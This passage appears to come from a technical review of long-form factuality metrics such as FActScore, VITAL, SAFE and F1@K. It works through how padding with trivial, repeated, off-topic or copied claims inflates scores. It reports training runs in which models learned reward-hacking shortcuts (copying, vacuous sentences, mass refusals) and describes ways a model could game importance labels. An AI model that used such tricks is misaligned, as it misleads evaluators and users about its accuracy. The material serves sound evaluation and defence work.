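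The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of claims. Checking every pair of claims for entailment in both directions takes n(n − 1) classifier calls, which is 380 for 20 claims, 1,560 for 40 and 9,900 for 100. Core also compares each claim with its sentence and with every stock statement. Jiang and colleagues ran the small classifiers on a single graphics card, and they describe the overhead as minimal because the work can run asynchronously. The overhead is reasonable for scoring a few hundred answers but could become a burden in reinforcement learning, and padding increases the computation needed to check each answer.

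### Settings in the released package

Jiang and colleagues have released Core as a Python package that wraps an existing splitting function. The wrapped function returns the filtered list, and the rest of the pipeline can stay as it is. The basic setting gives every claim the same weight. It removes repetitions but keeps any trivial claim that has no entailment relation with another kept claim. It also chooses arbitrarily within a chain like the Collins example. If the year is wrong, that sentence could score 1/1 or 0/1, depending on which of the four claims the solver picks.

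To get the behaviour described in the paper, users must turn on the informativeness weight and supply the topic and stock statements. The example in the package's instructions lists all nine stock statements for biographies but mistakenly has a comma only after the first. Python joins neighbouring strings that have no comma between them, so anyone who copies the example gets two stock statements, "X is a person" and one long string containing the other eight. The one-at-a-time comparison was meant to avoid long inputs like this. The example also leaves the value of ε for the user to fill in, and the documented list of settings doesn't include p.

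The package fixes a small problem with how the paper's formula handles off-topic claims. The formula subtracts ε before multiplying by the relevance weight, so an off-topic claim's final weight is exactly 0 and dropping it doesn't improve the solver's total. The package subtracts ε after multiplying, which makes the claim's final weight negative.

The documentation doesn't specify a score for an answer that loses all its claims. Core only returns a list of claims, so the metric has to handle the resulting 0/0. The near-zero results for GPT-2 suggest that Jiang and colleagues scored such answers as zero. Otherwise, almost every surviving claim in GPT-2's trivial biographies would have to be false, which would be surprising because even its repetitive biographies had 35.4% of their claims supported before filtering.

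The score assigned to answers with no remaining claims can greatly change the average. Suppose 40 of 100 answers lose all their claims and the other 60 have an average precision of 0.60. The overall average is 0.36 if the empty answers count as zero, 0.60 if they are left out, and 0.76 if they count as fully correct. Leaving them out would reward a model for writing only padding when it lacks information about a subject, because its worst answers would be excluded from the average. Zero is the safer score for an answer that presents padding as information. If an answer openly states that the model lacks the information, the pipeline should count it with the refusals, separately, before applying Core.

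## Removing duplicates, weighting by importance and checking relevance

Core filters out both trivial and repeated claims, but most other safeguards deal with only one kind of padding. The Renn answer is padded with four trivial claims, four repeated ones and two off-topic ones. The table gives the answer's precision after filters that make no mistakes.

| Claims removed | Supported | Precision |
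|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| Off-topic | 14 of 18 | 0.78 |
| Repeated | 12 of 16 | 0.75 |
| Trivial | 12 of 16 | 0.75 |
| Repeated and off-topic | 10 of 14 | 0.71 |
| All three kinds | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |

Even a perfect filter for one kind of padding removes at most a quarter of the 0.20 that the padding added to the score, because the remaining padding still dilutes the errors.

### Counting repeated sentences once

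Repetition distorted factuality scores before FActScore existed. *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of choosing a language model's next word. Beam search looks for the most probable sequence of words, while top-k sampling picks each word at random from the k most probable ones. The models continued the opening lines of popular Wikipedia pages, and a fact checker judged the first five sentences of each continuation as supported, refuted or unverifiable.

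One of the printed continuations contains the same sentence about Princess Margaret's dates and parents three times. A model could get a perfect score this way, so Massarelli and colleagues added versions of their measures that count only the first sentence in each group of equivalent sentences. They treat two sentences as equivalent if the checker reached the same verdict on both, supported or refuted, from the same evidence.

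They also had people check continuations of 200 openings:

| Measure | Top-k sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences marked as repetitions | 16.0% | 38.7% |
| Supported, out of all sentences | 27.2% | 44.6% |
| The same, counting repeats once | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Supported, out of supported and refuted sentences | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| The same, counting repeats once | 41.2% | 65.1% |

Beam search's large lead over sampling in supported sentences consisted entirely of repeats. The last two rows, which measure precision, barely differ. Removing repeats lowers precision only if the text repeats true claims more than false ones, as deliberate padding does. For ordinary text, the number of distinct supported claims is therefore a better indicator of repetition than precision.

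The third row also differs from ordinary deduplication because repeats stay in the denominator, so repetition lowers the score instead of leaving it unchanged. Under this rule, the padded Renn answer has 12 distinct supported claims out of 20, or 0.60, which happens to be its score before the padding. But splitters also produce overlapping claims from unpadded answers, so a claim-based metric with this rule would penalise them too. Massarelli and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring whole sentences.

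Comparing evidence can catch duplicates however they are worded. "Marine biology was her field" and "She worked as a marine biologist" probably rest on the same line of the encyclopedia entry, so the rule would merge them. But if that line also gives Renn's birthplace and year of birth, the rule would merge those facts as well, and three useful claims would count as one. This risk is greater for short claims than for whole sentences. The rule might also remove "Renn was a person", since the same line supports it, but the claims about Bergen would probably remain.

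Comparing words is a less reliable way to catch duplicates than comparing meanings. Massarelli and colleagues tried beam search with a rule against repeating any sequence of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), but people still marked 31.6% of the sentences as repetitions because the model changed a few words and kept the meaning.

### Removing the repeats that splitting creates

Some repetition comes from the scoring procedure itself. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) splits answers into structured facts and counts repeated parts once. Each fact has a base triple (subject, relation, object) and may have qualifiers that add details such as time or place. For example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion.

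A language model checks the complete fact against the evidence and, if it isn't supported, marks the part that is wrong. The triple and each qualifier count as separate units, and the score is the share of units that are supported. A fact about Apollo 11 with a correct triple and a wrong year as its only qualifier would score 1/2. This falls between the two scores for the misdated Michael Collins sentence, which were 3/4 without Core and 0/1 with Core.

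Qualifiers can cause repetition. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Ronaldo won two trophies while he played for Corinthians. The method may produce one fact for each trophy and attach "played for Corinthians" to both. That makes four units, although the sentence contains only three pieces of information. Counting the repeated qualifier once corrects the total.

To test this step, Liu and colleagues ran the pipeline with five language models on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the original FActScore study. The table gives the average difference between the pipeline's scores and the human scores, in percentage points.

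| Model running the pipeline | Full method | Repeats kept | Whole facts instead of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.21 | 8.50 | 9.20 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 8.24 | 8.80 | 9.31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 8.45 | 8.80 | 10.07 |
| GLM-5 | 8.06 | 8.64 | 9.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.85 | 8.22 | 9.55 |

Removing repeated claims reduced the error with every model, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Scoring triples and qualifiers separately reduced it by about three times as much.

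This experiment can't show whether TriQua resists padding, because the biographies weren't padded. Even if they had been, a metric that ignored the padding would have agreed less with the human scores, which count every supported claim, including repeated ones.

Whether TriQua counts paraphrases twice depends on how it matches units. A text comparison would count both (Renn, was, marine biologist) and (Renn, worked as, marine biologist), although they mean the same thing. Trivial and off-topic claims, such as (Renn, had, a name) and (Bergen, is in, Norway), also make valid triples.

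A model can also add safe details in qualifiers. Liu and colleagues accept a fact stating that Alberto Malesani managed Genoa, with a qualifier describing Genoa as an Italian club. This is a reasonable way to describe the sentence, but the qualifier counts as a unit, so mentioning that a well-known club is Italian earns as much credit as naming the club he managed.

### Scoring only the important claims

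Even without repeats, correct details can hide an answer's main error. Wanner and colleagues, who found that FActScore falls only slightly when the key information is false, proposed an alternative called VITAL. After the answer is split into claims, GPT-4o receives the question and the full list of claims, ranks the claims by importance to the question, and labels each one "vital", "okay" or "less important". It is instructed to ignore whether a claim is true, so a claim that answers the question wrongly still counts as vital.

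One VITAL score is the share of vital claims that are supported. Another records only whether an answer has any unsupported vital claim. Both effectively give vital claims a weight of 1 and all others 0. Wanner and colleagues also tried weights that fall steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom, but they left this version out of VITAL because it assumes that every claim matters more than the one ranked below it. They leave open how to find better weights.

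They compared the scores on original answers and on versions with the key information removed or falsified:

| Questions and score | Original | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer: FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Single answer: vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Single answer: answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
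| Open-ended: FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended: vital claims supported | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Open-ended: answers with an unsupported vital claim | 52.7% | 45.5% | 73.8% |

For questions with a single answer, falsifying the key information lowered FActScore by 6 points and the share of supported vital claims by 24 points. The two measures differed much less for open-ended requests such as biographies, where they fell by 5 and 7 points. A biography has no single most important fact, and GPT-4o labeled an average of 11.3 out of 29.0 claims in open-ended answers as vital, so one false claim still had little effect on the share of vital claims that were supported.

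The results may overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4o also wrote the answers and chose which information to falsify. Its judgment of which claim was most important was therefore likely to match its own labels. People or a different model might disagree with those labels more often.

VITAL should protect well against trivial and off-topic claims. In a published example about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", GPT-4o labeled the claim that it is a song as less important, so that claim doesn't affect either VITAL score.

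Repeating a claim can still inflate the score under VITAL. GPT-4o is instructed to group claims that address the same aspect of the question, but the example in its instructions labels both claims in such a group as vital. Suppose the vital claims in the original Renn answer are her profession, the coral, the expedition, the book and the medal, and three of the five are supported, for a score of 0.60. Adding four paraphrases of her profession, all labeled vital, raises the score to 7 of 9, or 0.78. Under ordinary precision, the same paraphrases raise it from 6 of 10, or 0.60, to 10 of 14, or 0.71. The increase is larger under VITAL because it counts fewer claims.

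The all-or-nothing version doesn't have this weakness, because adding supported claims can't remove an unsupported vital one. But an answer can still pass by leaving out the vital information. Removing the key information slightly reduced the share of answers with an unsupported vital claim, as the table shows.

### Whether a model could game the importance labels

The labels in the song example are not very stable. When the answer named the wrong songwriters, GPT-4o labeled four claims as vital: the two false names, that "the duo" had written the song, and that they had written it specifically for Whitney Houston. In the original answer, it had labeled the claim that they wrote it for Houston as just "okay". If a checker took "the duo" to mean the real songwriters, two of the wrong answer's four vital claims would be supported, whereas none would be if only the two false names were labeled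 vital.

The labels also depend on the other claims in the list. After Wanner and colleagues had the songwriters' names removed, the labels for the year of release and the song's chart success rose from "less important" to "okay". This suggests that weak claims look more important when an answer contains nothing better. No claim in that version was labeled vital, so the share of supported vital claims would be undefined (0/0).

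A model in training could exploit this by repeating a safe claim that answers the question directly, wording vague claims as direct answers, or moving risky details into asides that the judge is likely to ignore. Wanner and colleagues tested edited answers, not answers from a model trained to raise a VITAL score, so their experiments don't show how easily a model would learn these tricks. The all-or-nothing version would be harder to inflate with extra claims but would still depend on labels that a model could influence.

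### What a relevance check removes

SAFE makes a simpler judgment than VITAL. It labels each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question and leaves the irrelevant ones out of the score. If it labelled both claims about Bergen irrelevant, the padded Renn answer would score 14/18, or 0.78, instead of 0.80.

Song and colleagues object that this check discards verifiable claims. As a result, the score can miss errors. If the answer also said that Bergen is the capital of Norway, a relevance filter might remove the claim before anyone checked it. The error would then have no effect on the score, even though it misinformed the reader.

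They also criticise SAFE's speed, cost and evaluation. In 2024, SAFE took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4, and the instructions for the rewriting and relevance steps alone cost about $1.70. SAFE's designers had tested it only on FActScore's biographies. A later comparison of two prompt sets found fewer off-topic claims in biographies than in other kinds of answers. If that holds for FActScore's biographies, they are a weaker test of a relevance filter.

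VeriScore has no relevance check. It scores only verifiable claims, which excludes personal remarks such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" but not facts about the wrong subject. Song and colleagues' example of a verifiable state is that Westborough is a town in Worcester, Massachusetts. "Bergen is in Norway" has the same form, so VeriScore would count it in a biography of Renn.

Discarding verifiable claims is a fault if the score is meant to measure how often a model says something false, because that requires checking every verifiable claim. But a score meant to deny credit for off-topic facts has to ignore or penalise some verifiable claims. Mistakes by the filter are a problem in either case, and in the later study of training methods, human reviewers confirmed only 55% of a relevance filter's removals.

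One compromise is to keep irrelevant claims in T without counting them in S. The padded Renn answer would then score 14/20, or 0.70, and an off-topic error would still lower the score. But helpful background would also lower it, as would every relevant claim that the filter wrongly rejects.

Better relevance checks would still let through trivial and repeated claims. "Renn was a person" is about Renn, and trivial claims like it raised SAFE's scores in Jiang and colleagues' tests despite the relevance check. "She worked as a marine biologist" directly answers a request for her biography, and a judge given only the question and one claim can't detect that the claim repeats an earlier part of the answer.

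### Checking a sentence against the question alone

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (October 2026) describes a test for triviality that needs no list of stock statements. It applies to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question from passages found by a search. A trained checker estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence of the answer, and a sentence counts as supported if that probability is at least 0.5. The test then runs the same checker with the question in place of the passages. A sentence that still passes needs no evidence and counts as vacuous. For a question about a song, one example is "The song was released."

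If the request is "Tell me a bio of Edda Renn", the checker would probably catch "Renn was a person" and "She had a name" as trivial. It might miss "Some people knew her", because a request for a biography suggests this but doesn't state it. If it caught all four trivial claims, the padded answer would score 12/16, or 0.75. If the request were "Who was the marine biologist Edda Renn?", every statement of her profession would be trivial too. Core would still keep one of those statements, because its stock statements don't include the question.

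The test can't detect paraphrases of something the question doesn't mention, because it never compares a sentence with the rest of the answer. It also lets through the claims about Bergen, since the request for a biography doesn't support them. It may be too strict with yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether Renn discovered a coral, a checker might treat it as evidence for "Renn discovered a coral" and reject a useful answer.

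### Copying and the effect of common defences

The same paper reports the effect of using the share of supported sentences as the training reward. The easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one from the passages. In a set of human-labeled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves. The paper counts a sentence as copied if at least half its words are in sequences of five or more words that also appear in the passages.

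If s_c is the share of copied sentences that are supported, s_a the share of self-written ones, and ρ the share of the answer's sentences that are copied, then the reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

With the human error rates, R rises from 0.878 for an answer with no copied sentences to 0.981 for one that is entirely copied, although the model is no better at writing accurate sentences. Copied sentences can be useful, so they aren't necessarily padding, but they raise the average for the same reason padding does.

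The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. The table includes two common defences. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour, and a copy penalty subtracts a small amount from the reward in proportion to the copied text. "Correct answers found" is the share of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the model's text.

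| Training | Reward | Correct answers found | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Vacuous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 41.8% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
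| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4% | 43.8% | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

Every method raised the reward but reduced the share of correct answers found. With plain GRPO, the model learned to copy a short passage and stop. The KL penalty prevented the extra copying, but the model refused more questions and wrote more vacuous sentences. With the copy penalty, it refused almost two-thirds of the questions. Some refusals are probably also counted as vacuous sentences, because the checker can accept a refusal without the passages.

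After plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B gave even emptier responses on ASQA, where its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8%, but it gave only 0.5% of the correct answers. This is the clearest example so far of a model learning trivial padding from a reward, although the trivial sentences replaced the answer instead of being added to it.

The researchers conclude that common defences only replace one shortcut with another. Across four models, five sets of questions and three methods (the KL penalty, the copy penalty and a reward for each supported sentence), they found a shortcut in 55 of 60 results. They counted as a shortcut any rise of more than 3 points in copying, vacuous sentences or refusals, or any drop of more than 15% in length. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 3, the number falls to 29. The pattern is common, but many of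 the shifts are small, and each result comes from a single training run.

### Rewarding sentences separately

Their own method, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence no credit if it is copied, vacuous or unsupported. Otherwise, the credit depends on the checker's estimated probability p that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

This rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to about 0.58 at p = 0.75 and 1 at p = 1. Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences sampled for the same question, whereas ordinary GRPO compares whole answers. In samples from the untrained models, ordinary GRPO would have reinforced 59% of the vacuous sentences whose probability it changed. Under the new method, a vacuous sentence always ranks last and is never reinforced.

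In the median case, training with this method reduced the error rate of self-written sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the vacuous share fell from 27.9% to 13.3% on average over the five sets of questions. It fell only to 19.1% without the vacuity test, so the test accounts for less than half of the improvement. Leaving the test out also raised the error rate on questions written by experts from 3.7% to 7.5%, but slightly lowered it on two of the other sets.

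Two language-model judges rated the trained models' answers about as good as the untrained models' answers. Human annotators preferred the trained models' answers in 22 of 75 comparisons and the untrained models' in 12, with ties in the rest. The credit for a sentence doesn't depend on whether the answer has already said the same thing, which could encourage repetition. But the language-model judges were told that a repeated or padded point adds nothing, so their ratings don't suggest that training greatly increased repetition.

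The method gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so the trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. One judge usually preferred the refusal in those cases.

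## Adding recall and length terms to the score

Every safeguard so far restricts which claims count. Some metrics instead change the formula, because precision also favours answers that say very little, such as one whose only claim is that Renn was a marine biologist. Recall terms and length penalties lower the score of such an answer, and most do so by counting claims. Unless something checks that those claims are distinct and informative, padding raises the score twice, through precision and through the count.

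### F1@K on the padded answer

F1@K combines precision with recall, which is S/K capped at 1. With K = 20, versions of the Renn answer score as follows.

| Version of the answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "Renn was a marine biologist" | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| The same claim twenty times | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Original | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Four unsupported claims deleted | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
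| Two unsupported claims corrected | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| All four unsupported claims corrected | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Ten padding claims added | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

As intended, the recall term lowers the one-claim answer's score from 1.00 to 0.10, but repeating the claim twenty times brings it back to 1.00. Padding the original answer doubles its F1@20, from 0.40 to 0.80, while its precision rises only from 0.60 to 0.80. The padded answer, with its four errors, also scores higher than the ten-claim answer that has none, so a model trained on this score would gain more from padding than from correcting every mistake.

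The reason is that F1@K sets a much lower bar for additional claims. As long as S is no higher than K, F1@K equals 2S/(T + K). Adding m claims, of which a share q are supported, changes it to 2(S + qm)/(T + K + m), and the score rises exactly when

q > F/2

where F is the F1@K before the addition. Precision rises only when q is above P. For the Renn answer, the added claims have to pass more than 60% of the time to raise precision but only 20% of the time to raise F1@20. If a model added eight guesses and two were right, precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.44 and F1@20 would rise from 0.40 to 0.42.

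Once S reaches K, recall stays at 1, so F1@K is 2P/(1 + P). Padding then raises the score only if q is above P, as with plain precision.

### The length penalty in FActScore's code

The definition of FActScore has no recall or length term, but the released package applies a length penalty unless the user turns it off. A copy of the code on uithub, a site that displays code repositories as plain text, shows the rule. The code multiplies the precision of an answer with T claims by

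exp(1 − γ/T) if T ≤ γ, and by 1 otherwise

with γ set at 10 by default. In the package's instructions, Min and colleagues explain that ten claims correspond to about two sentences and that the penalty usually doesn't change the ranking of models, unless some of them write very short answers all the time.

An answer with three claims, all of them true, scores exp(1 − 10/3), or about 0.10. If the model repeats those claims until there are ten, the length penalty disappears and the answer scores 1.00. The code removes exact duplicates only among claims from the same sentence, so even a word-for-word copy of an earlier sentence adds to the count.

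T also counts unsupported claims, so adding errors reduces the penalty too. An answer with three true claims and seven invented ones scores 0.30, about three times as much as the true claims alone. Deleting the four unsupported claims from the Renn answer raises its precision to 1.00, but the score is then multiplied by a penalty of exp(1 − 10/6), or 0.51, so it falls from 0.60 to 0.51. For very short answers, the default setting can therefore lower a model's score for leaving out unsupported claims.

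The length penalty can also favour answers with no claims over short, true ones. If the splitter finds no claims in an answer, the code leaves that answer out of the average, whereas an answer with one true claim scores about 0.0001. The package recognises refusals stated in words only if the user switches that feature on. Otherwise, it sends a sentence such as "I'm sorry, I have no information about her" to the splitter like any other answer.

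Anyone implementing the penalty should copy the formula from the code. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same penalty and justifies it on the grounds that a response with a single, correct fact would otherwise score higher than one with 99 correct facts out of 100. But the paper prints the formula as exp((1 − γ)/T), which matches the code only when T is 1. At ten claims, the code applies no penalty, while the printed formula multiplies the score by 0.41. At eleven claims, that multiplier jumps to 1.

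The package returns the score both with and without the penalty. The unpenalised score is comparable with the results in the FActScore paper, because Min and colleagues' script for reproducing them averages the verdicts without a penalty.

### Choosing K

A threshold of ten claims affects only very short answers. K is usually higher, so it affects many more. In SAFE, the person running the evaluation chooses K. Song and colleagues instead use the median claim count, which was 11 for everyday requests to ChatGPT, 21 for questions from two Reddit forums, 26 for biographies and 32 for LongFact.

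The median has one clear advantage in that it adjusts to the splitter. In the comparison of splitting methods described earlier, two methods gave the same biographies a precision of 33.0%, but one found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and the other found 43.5. With K fixed at 26, and treating these averages as the counts for a single answer, F1@K would be 0.29 under the first method and 0.41 under the second. A median calculated separately for each splitter would rise with the number of claims and remove most of this difference.

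But the median also depends on which other models are in the comparison. If they start padding their answers, K rises, and a concise model loses recall even though its own answers haven't changed. Song and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem on FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need short answers, where concise models are penalized when others add background information. Length can also make a large difference where long answers are appropriate. Of two versions of GPT-3.5, the one that wrote 16 sentences per answer scored 56.0 on average, and the one that wrote about 9 scored 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the second model's lower score to lower recall.

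Setting K to the median also leaves a lot of room for padding. At least half the answers then have no more than K claims in total, and nearly all of those have fewer than K supported claims, so every padding claim in them still counts toward both terms.

Neither method of setting K accounts for how much there is to say about a subject. Suppose the encyclopedia entry on Renn contains twelve facts, and a model states all twelve correctly and then stops. With K at 26, its F1@K is 24/38, or 0.63. Judging by the entry, the response omits nothing useful, so only padding can raise the score, and fourteen padding claims would raise it to 1.00.

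Chen, Kulikov and colleagues object to K on similar grounds. They call it "semi-arbitrary" and argue that it doesn't reflect how many claims a complete answer should contain. (They also say recall can exceed 1, but it can't under the formula in the VeriScore paper.) They therefore report the detail level, S, next to precision, and the detail term in their training reward also uses S without dividing it by K.

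Their own results show that the choice of K can change which model scores higher. On LongFact, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B had a precision of 73.6% with 33.8 supported claims per answer. QwQ 32B, a related model that reasons before answering, had a precision of 56.7% with 42.8 supported claims. If we again treat the averages as single answers, Qwen 2.5 scores 0.85 and QwQ 0.72 with Song and colleagues' K of 32. With K at 100, the value used for FactAlign, QwQ scores 0.49 and Qwen 2.5 scores 0.46. Precision and the number of supported claims are easier to interpret separately. QwQ gives the reader nine more supported claims per answer and about 21 more unsupported ones, and whether that is better depends on what the answer is for.

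Padding raises S, the number of supported claims, from 6 to 16 in the Renn example, so reporting S doesn't prevent padding. Reporting S together with the number of unsupported claims, T − S, is more informative because padding can't reduce T − S. The FActScore package reports only the average of T, the total number of claims. Its instructions describe this average as an indication of "factual recall", even though T includes errors.

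### What happens to precision in longer answers

Any recall term that counts claims encourages longer answers, and Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's longest biographies were four points less precise than its shortest. Length itself was probably responsible, because they kept the request the same and changed only an instruction to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They used the 183 people from the original FActScore study and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus.

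The details in a long biography are probably less likely to appear on the subject's Wikipedia page, so a checker that reads only that page could make long answers look worse than they are. Zhao and colleagues' checker starts with Wikipedia, then searches the web for any claim that fails. On 786 claims that three people had checked with full access to the internet, it agreed with the majority verdict 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE and 70.0% for FActScore. Because it still disagreed on about one claim in ten, a decline of four points is convincing only if the checker makes mistakes at a similar rate in short and long answers. That seems plausible, but these agreement figures can't confirm it.

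The errors hardly clustered. A claim was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was, with a correlation of about 0.1, and there was no measurable effect beyond that. This is further evidence that early errors don't build up over an answer.

The decline in precision does not always lower F1@K. By the estimate given earlier, about 89.5% of the claims in the additional 400 words were supported. Below K, adding claims raises F1@K whenever q is above F/2, which is at most 50%, so the extra detail raises the score even though it lowers precision. Above K, the same detail lowers both. Rewarding extra detail up to K is reasonable for a metric meant to favour complete answers. But trivial claims can pass even more often than genuine detail and require no knowledge of the subject, so the metric also rewards a model that is short of facts for padding its answer up to K.

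### Recall against a list of expected facts

Recall ordinarily means the share of expected facts that an answer contains, so calculating it requires a list of those facts. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such lists automatically and used them as part of a training reward.

They made the list for each question before training, in four steps:

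1. Sample eight answers from the base model, with settings that make the answers vary.
2. Extract the claims from all eight.
3. Check each claim against ten documents retrieved from Wikipedia, and keep the supported ones.
4. Remove duplicates and unimportant claims.

During training, a model compares each item on the list with the new answer and labels it consistent, contradictory or missing. Recall is then

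consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

Suppose the list for Edda Renn has ten items. The original answer gets six right, so its recall is 0.60. It contradicts two, because according to the list she trained in Oslo and died in 1988, and it omits two others, say a museum post and a second species she described. Adding ten padding claims leaves recall at 0.60, since none matches an item the answer had missed. Stating her profession five times still matches only one item. The one-claim answer gets 0.10. Correcting the two contradictions in the original answer raises its recall to 0.80.

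Padding has no effect here because the denominator is the length of the list, which the model being trained can't change. If the list contained "Renn was a person", or gave her profession twice, an answer could earn some undeserved credit, but only once per item. Removing repeated and trivial items from a fixed list is much easier than removing them from every new answer, and a person could check the result.

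Renn's invented medal and expedition aren't on the list, so they affect neither recall nor the precision that Li and colleagues calculate from the consistent and contradictory items. To penalise such inventions, Li and colleagues also have a trained model score every claim in the answer for truthfulness, and they add the average score to the reward. But padding can inflate this average too. Even if the model scored every claim perfectly, the ten padding claims would raise this part of the reward from 0.60 to 0.80.

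Li and colleagues also tried a variant that averages only the claims the list doesn't cover, which may be even easier to inflate. The original Renn answer has two such claims, about the medal and the expedition, and their average is 0. Adding the two true claims about Bergen would raise it to 0.50. Other parts of the reward discourage padding, including a penalty for excessive length and a small bonus for general answer quality.

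The list in Li and colleagues' method can include only facts that appeared in at least one of the base model's eight samples. That suits their purpose of training a model to include the facts it has already learned without adding fabricated ones. Such a list would be a poor basis for comparing different models, because a model that had learned only three facts about Renn could achieve full recall by including those three. Li and colleagues therefore evaluate the trained models with other measures, including FActScore and F1@K. They report a better balance of precision and recall than when they trained on FActScore, but F1@K counts claims, so padding could account for part of any improvement measured that way.

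GAMUT, a benchmark from *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), evaluates answers against prepared lists. A language model judges whether the answer meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each item. Partly met items earn some credit, missed items earn none, and contradicted items lower the score. Giving the wrong year for Renn's death would therefore lower the score more than leaving it out. Li and colleagues' recall treats the two errors alike, and their precision term accounts for the difference.

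The benchmark also groups the items by importance and gives each group a fixed weight, so a long list of background details can't outweigh the few items that answer the question. This deals with both repetition and equal weighting, but only for questions that already have a list. FActScore and VeriScore don't need a list of what an answer should contain, which is a large part of why researchers still use them.

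## Checking a reported score for padding

A reader with only the published figures can look at the claim counts and compare a gain with the measurement noise. The other three checks need the answers and their claim lists, and one also needs the scorer.

### 1. Get the counts

Besides the score, a reader needs the average number of claims per answer (T), the number supported (S), the length of the answers and the share of prompts the model declined. Padding doesn't change the number of unsupported claims, T − S. When one model has higher precision than another, the counts suggest different explanations:

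- If T is higher and T − S is about the same, nearly all the additional claims passed. Padding is a likely cause, because genuine detail usually brings some errors with it.
- If T − S is lower and T is about the same, the model made fewer errors or replaced risky claims with trivial or vague ones. The counts can't tell these apart.
- If both T and the length are lower, the model is saying less.
- If T is higher but the length isn't, the text is denser or the splitter has changed.
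- If the model declines more prompts, it may be answering only the easier ones.

The FActScore package reports T, the number of claims per answer, but not S, the number supported. Multiplying T by the unpenalised score gives a rough estimate of S. The package's instructions, reproduced on the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, list GPT-4 at 73.1% with 60.8 claims per answer and ChatGPT at 71.6% with 37.0. GPT-4 therefore made about 44 supported and 16 unsupported claims per answer, and ChatGPT about 26 and 11. Roughly 75% of GPT-4's additional claims were supported, close to ChatGPT's overall precision, so they look like ordinary detail rather than padding.

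*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports a gain that passes this check. On 190 prompts, the released FactAlign model had a precision of 0.730, compared with 0.675 for the model it was trained from. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. If only the supported claims had changed, precision would have been 0.688, so most of the gain came from fewer unsupported claims.

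The same study shows why refusals matter. In a test of 500 short questions, the released KnowRL model's accuracy on the questions it answered was 5.71%, up from 2.00% before training. But it declined 93.0% of the questions, up from 10.2%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

### 2. Remove the padding and rescore

The safest way to rescore is to keep the original claims and verdicts and delete only the padding. Splitting the answers into claims again would add noise, since Amatya and colleagues found that two scoring runs on the same answers return identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. Removing repeated, trivial and off-topic claims in separate passes shows how much each kind contributed to the score.

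The filter should also run on the comparison model's answers, because ordinary answers contain some padding and splitters create more. If the gain disappears after filtering, it came from the deleted claims. If it remains, those kinds of padding don't explain it, although vague wording still might. If both models lose about the same amount, the cause is probably something they share, such as the splitter or an overly strict filter. If precision stays the same while S falls sharply, the answers repeat errors about as often as correct claims, and the padding inflated only the detail level.

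A change in ranking needs a significance test before anyone relies on it. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward and compared its precision with that of the untrained model. On biographies, applying a relevance filter moved the trained model from 0.9 points behind to 1.8 points ahead. On Alpaca-Fact, it went from 0.6 points ahead to 2.0 points behind. None of these four differences was statistically significant.

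### 3. Add padding on purpose

This check tests the metric itself. The tester takes a sample of answers that includes obscure subjects, appends ten trivial sentences to each, and scores them again. The tester then repeats the test with ten paraphrases of a supported claim, and with ten true statements about another subject. Jiang and colleagues trained models to write the padding, but handwritten sentences should be enough for a quick version. Scoring the padding alone gives q, which is used in the padding formula to predict the rise in score.

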